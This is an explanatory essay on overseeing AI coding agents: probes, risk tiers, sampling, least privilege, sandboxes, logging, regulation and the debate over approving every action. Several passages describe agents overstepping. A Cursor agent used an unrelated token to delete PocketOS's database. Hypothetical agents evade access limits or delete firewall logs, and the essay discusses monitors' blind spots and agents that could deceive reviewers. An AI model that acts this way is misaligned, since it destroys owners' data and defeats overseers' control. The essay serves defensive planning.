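Fayyazi and colleagues tested a probe that read an agent's internal activity just before the agent wrote each tool call. Across four open models doing simulated tasks, the probe flagged 84% to 98% of unauthorized actions and 7% to 14% of important authorized ones. That is far better than picking actions to check at random. But the agents had usually read the fact that determined whether the action was allowed, so the probe had something to detect. In the case of the colleague's files, no one had told the agent the rule, so a probe would probably have found nothing. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a company using another firm's model normally lacks.

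Once the agent had written its plan, AI monitors that read the text did as well as the probe or slightly better. The probe still took less compute to run, which makes it better suited to screening every action than to making the final decision.

### Sorting deployments instead of actions

Before an agent starts work, a company can also decide how closely to watch it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend basing this on the risk of each deployment, meaning an agent and the job it does. They contrast an agent that summarizes meeting notes with one that runs compliance checks on loan applications. In their view, engineering budgets currently determine what companies monitor, and they compare this to a hospital choosing which patients to monitor by the price of the sensors.

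Sorting by deployment takes little effort because someone makes the decision once, using facts that are easy to find, such as what data the agent can reach. It also doesn't rely on a monitor judging each command correctly. Under the cost rule, it works well when *L* varies mostly between deployments.

Tiers work less well when risk varies within one deployment. The billing agent mostly reads files and runs tests, but it can also delete invoices. If the firm puts the agent in a high tier, it wastes close checks on thousands of harmless reads, but in a low tier the deletions get little attention. A deployment's risk can also change when someone connects a new tool, such as an email account for the agent that summarizes meetings.

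Some engineers choose the level of checking by session. Vorwerck interviewed a cloud engineer at Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but checks each tool call by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. He weighs the time he would save against how likely a mistake is and "how catastrophic that would be", which is close to the cost rule. An engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health instead chose by kind of action, setting auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

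A firm can combine the two kinds of sorting, using the deployment's tier to decide how much to spend on monitoring an agent and action-level sorting to direct most of that spending to the few actions that need it.

### What random sampling adds

A firm that checks only the actions its monitor flags can count the false alarms but not the harmful actions the monitor missed. To estimate those, it also has to check some of the actions the monitor allowed, and choosing them at random makes the estimate unbiased. If people examine 3,000 such actions thoroughly and find nothing wrong, the rate of harmful actions among those allowed is probably below one in 1,000. A random sample also covers kinds of harm that nobody thought to write a rule for.

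Random sampling is a poor way to stop rare harm, though. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network security teams log only a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. A data theft that takes 5,000 packets would leave about five in the sample, enough to notice. But a deletion is a single action, and the same rate would miss it 999 times out of 1,000.

Even measuring how often dangerous actions are missed takes a large sample, because misses are rare. In the example with ten dangerous actions, auto mode allows about 9,952 actions, of which 1.7 on average are dangerous. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a firm would have to examine about 17,500 allowed actions from several such batches. It can reduce the work by sampling shell commands more heavily than file reads, as long as it adjusts for the different sampling rates when it calculates the total.

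Sampling is more useful for problems that recur. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors select some of an AI lab's research contributions and question the staff responsible, who must explain the work without AI help. If staff routinely approve work they don't understand, a modest number of audits should reveal it.

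When real failures are too rare to measure, a firm can test its reviewers with planted ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends adding known-bad items to the approval requests and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they stop 83 of 100, their catch rate on such items is probably between 74% and 89%, a far more precise estimate than the firm could get by waiting for real accidents. Planted items may be easier to spot than real mistakes, and frequent planting could make reviewers more alert than usual.

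The same guidance recommends capping the number of reviews per person in each risk tier. When requests exceed the cap, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

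## What should apply to every action, whatever its risk?

Targeted checking leaves most actions unreviewed because a rule or a model has classified them as safe, and some of those classifications will be wrong. A firm can limit the damage with measures that apply to every action and so don't depend on a risk estimate.

Measures that apply to every action differ greatly in how much attention they require. If a person must approve every action, each approval takes time, and approval fatigue sets in. A limit on every action, such as a credential that can't reach the invoices, takes work only when someone sets it up or changes it. Codex's sandbox, for example, holds every action to the same limits, and nobody has to review the actions that stay within them. A record of every action takes almost no work until someone reads it.

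Limits are also easier to audit than judgments. An auditor can read the list of an agent's permissions and try a forbidden action to see whether it fails. To audit an AI reviewer, the auditor needs a large sample of its decisions and someone to say which were right. Even then, the reviewer may decide differently next time, as Claude Code's reviewer did in repeated runs.

Limits can also prevent some failures that nobody predicted, if they list the actions an agent is permitted to take. If the billing agent can reach only one repository and one storage folder, it can't alter the payroll system, even if nobody imagined that it would try. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that limits don't cover unforeseeable failures, and that monitoring exists for those. Their argument holds for a list of forbidden actions, which omits whatever its author didn't think of.

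In *NIST RFI Response*, Mallah (2026) recommends permissions of this second type, granted explicitly for defined actions. He was writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, in response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had asked about agent security.

### Narrow access rights

An agent should hold only the access that its task requires, a principle security engineers call *least privilege*. It is central to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide written with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies recommend limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times needed, and using credentials that expire when the job ends. They also want software to check the agent's permissions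 at every request, because an attacker can exploit a permission that the system checked only at startup.

In the billing example, the firm could give the agent a credential that lets it delete files only in the test folder. If the faulty pattern also matched invoices in another folder, the storage service would refuse to delete them, even if nobody noticed the mistake. The credential would not protect invoices kept in the same folder as the test files.

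Access rights limit which systems and data an agent can use, but not what it does with them. In a submission to NIST, Anthropic (2026) gives hypothetical examples in which every step is within the agent's permissions. An agent barred from the personnel system works out employees' salaries from budget documents and offer letters that it is allowed to read. Another agent has no access to email, so it passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation.

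Anthropic points out that a firm can tightly restrict the access of an agent built for one workflow, but an agent meant to handle whatever the user asks needs broader access. Coding agents are closer to the second kind, so they depend more on other safeguards.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits the damage when the agent or its reviewer makes a mistake. Anthropic compares two agents that fall for the same prompt injection. One runs in a tight sandbox with few tools. The other has broad access to files and stored credentials, so it can do far more harm.

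The sandbox also determines how much checking is still needed. According to Anthropic, a tighter boundary lets the agent work more freely inside it, while a more open environment relies more on approval of individual actions. Outgoing network traffic deserves particular attention because data can leave the system only through it.

But most useful work requires some openings in that boundary. If a programmer lets an agent download software from a code-hosting site, the agent may be able to upload customer records to the same site. A sandbox that filters only by the site's address can't block the upload without blocking the download too. The sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it.

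### Prohibitions that no reviewer can waive

Auto mode has a few absolute rules, which Anthropic calls *hard denies*, and an organization can add its own. These rules apply even when the user consents, so the reviewer can't break them by wrongly inferring consent, which was its most common error among the misses Anthropic examined.

Even an absolute prohibition works only if the reviewer recognizes that an action falls under it. If the reviewer mistakes an upload of customer records for a routine backup, it will allow the upload.

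A fixed rule in software doesn't rely on an AI model's judgment, but it can be too narrow. A rule that blocks the usual command for deleting files won't stop a Python program that deletes the same files. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends enforcing such limits in the tool itself. For example, instead of instructing the agent not to write to a database, an organization can make the database tool read-only, so that any write fails however the agent phrases the call.

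Absolute bans work only for actions that the agent should never take in its job. A ban on deleting cloud files would have saved the invoices, but it would also have blocked the cleanup the programmer asked for.

### Complete logs

A complete log records the actions the monitor allowed as well as those it stopped, so an investigator can find mistakes that nobody noticed at the time. Mallah wants the log to include the agent's plans and every tool call, in a form that reveals tampering. The final output alone doesn't show how the agent produced it.

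The agent must not be able to change the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with broad write access that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The agencies recommend isolating agents from the logs and holding any request to delete them until a person approves it.

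Mallah warns that an agent could gather data and credentials through a long series of permitted actions. Someone reading a month of records might notice the pattern.

Someone may read the logs too late. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an agent inside Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Logs can also be misleading. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a purchasing agent and approves payments through the agent. The records look legitimate because they show a trusted agent using its own permissions.

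The agencies acknowledge that agents' logs are long, repetitive and hard to interpret, and suggest more compact formats. Srikumar and Nguyen would leave some reasoning steps and tool calls out of the log to save money. But someone then has to decide in advance which details will matter, and the log is less useful when an agent fails in an unexpected way.

### Who reads the logs?

AI companies already use AI monitors to review transcripts of their internal agents' work after it is done, and people examine the ones the monitors flag as suspicious. These agents do tasks such as safety research and model training, and the companies worry that a model with goals of its own could sabotage that work.

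Outsiders can't tell how well this monitoring works, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about it. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags test transcripts containing harmful actions. Later filters can discard a flagged transcript, though, and Anthropic doesn't report how many reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

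Without the missing figures, an outsider who knows only what share of harmful transcripts the monitor flags can't tell what share the company catches. Suppose the monitor flags 90% of harmful transcripts, the filters pass on 60% of those, and the human reviewers recognize 80% of what reaches them. The company would then catch about 43% of the harmful transcripts (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 22% if the monitor covered only half of the agents' work.

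GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of activity they monitor, the share of test transcripts that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. The delay matters because a company that finds sabotage after a month may have relied on the damaged work in the meantime.

### How PocketOS lost its database

The deletion of PocketOS's production database and backups, which the company kept with the cloud provider Railway, shows how these measures work in practice. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, it happened on April 24, 2026, while a coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on the staging environment.

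The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes a post in which PocketOS's founder described the cause. The agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also gave full authority over Railway's programming interface, including the power to delete stored data. The founder says Railway gave no warning of this when PocketOS created the token.

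Narrow access rights would have prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the command if the token had covered only web domains. But a customer can't limit a credential's access if the provider doesn't offer a narrower credential or make clear how much the credential allows. The Daily WTF also faults PocketOS for keeping the token in its code.

A sandbox would have helped if it had hidden the file containing the token or blocked the connection to Railway. But the agent may have needed that connection for its assigned work if the staging environment also ran on Railway.

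A prohibition would have worked best if Railway had enforced it, because Railway could recognize a deletion however the agent requested it. Railway already had a milder safeguard on its website, where deleted data remained recoverable for 48 hours, but deletions through the programming interface took effect immediately. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reports that Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

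The delay doesn't depend on anyone judging whether a deletion is dangerous. It wouldn't have kept the car-rental businesses online, but it would have let PocketOS undo the deletion without waiting for Railway to recover the data. A log could only have helped explain what had happened.

### What the law and official guides require

The EU AI Act sets rules for logging and human oversight of *high-risk* systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that fixes a billing program.

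Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the article doesn't explicitly require a record of every tool call. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to override its output and stop it.

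Article 14 requires people to approve individual results in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on July 27 moved the date for stand-alone systems to December 2, 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*.

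The two government guides are advice, so organizations can adopt them now or ignore them. Neither asks a person to approve every action.

| | Uniform measures | When a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logging of relevant events | Matches from remote biometric identification |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Narrow access, a permission check by software on every request, comprehensive logs | High-impact actions and those where an error is costly |
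| IMDA | Access limits, logging and monitoring | High-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions |

The agencies' guide is the stricter of the two. It advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would leave fewer dangerous actions to approve. It also recommends that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. Its examples of potentially harmful actions include system resets, deletion of critical records and sending data out over the network. A coding agent uses the network often, so a firm that required approval for all outgoing traffic could bring back a large share of the approval prompts it wanted to avoid.

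IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. It recommends checking whether human approval still works, for example by tracking how often people reject actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. IMDA also advises blocking an action if the people who approve actions can't be reached.

One of its case studies shows how an agent that asks for approval of most actions can end up asking for fewer in practice. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy reads files freely but by default asks before it edits them, runs a shell command or uses the network. Approval to edit lasts for the rest of the session, and approval of a shell command can be permanent for that project or command.

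### The dispute over mandatory approval

Anthropic opposes rules that would require human approval of every action. It told NIST that much of the efficiency gain would disappear and that "the person might as well do the task directly". It also argued that people stop reading approval prompts when an agent takes hundreds of actions in a session, and that faster models will leave even less time for review. It thinks a detailed mandate could lock in one design before anyone knows which designs work best. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, Anthropic's researchers would instead ask whether people can monitor the agent effectively and intervene.

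Anthropic sells coding agents and benefits when customers let them work longer without interruption. A mandate would also have ruled out the default that Anthropic introduced five months later. In its submission, Anthropic appeals to US competitiveness as well as to safety. But independent studies also support the argument about attention, because they found that people approve many actions they should refuse.

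The efficiency argument is weaker for short tasks. At 33 seconds each, the ten approvals in the billing example would take five and a half minutes, probably less time than fixing the program by hand. Approving all 300 actions in a longer session would take nearly three hours.

Even Anthropic told NIST that approval of individual actions "remain[s] an important backstop today". Auto mode still falls back on it after repeated blocks.

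Mallah makes the strongest opposing case. He objects to relying on an AI reviewer as the main safeguard, because an agent that can deceive human evaluators could in principle deceive an AI one too. He also cites research suggesting that such supervision breaks down when the agent is more capable than its monitor. He would therefore rely first on fixed controls outside the model, which an agent can't persuade, and use AI reviewers only as a supplement. Trębacz and colleagues partly agree, since they don't expect systems like Auto-review to provide firm guarantees.

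Fixed controls can also fail. The token already allowed the deletion, so nobody had to deceive Railway's permission system. That is a reason to set the controls more carefully, but it doesn't resolve Mallah's worry about a capable agent that hides its aims.

The two sides agree on more than the word "mandate" suggests. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026), a review of the submissions to NIST, lists fixed enforcement rules, least privilege and human oversight matched to risk among the most common requests. Mallah wants a person to authorize actions that are irreversible or that affect the outside world, not every action. Auto mode and Auto-review can approve some of these actions without a person.

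How often Mallah's rule would interrupt an agent depends on the agent's job. A coding agent might seldom have to stop for an irreversible action. An agent that answers customers' emails would have to stop before every reply, and the person approving the replies would soon face the same constant prompts as a programmer who approves every command.
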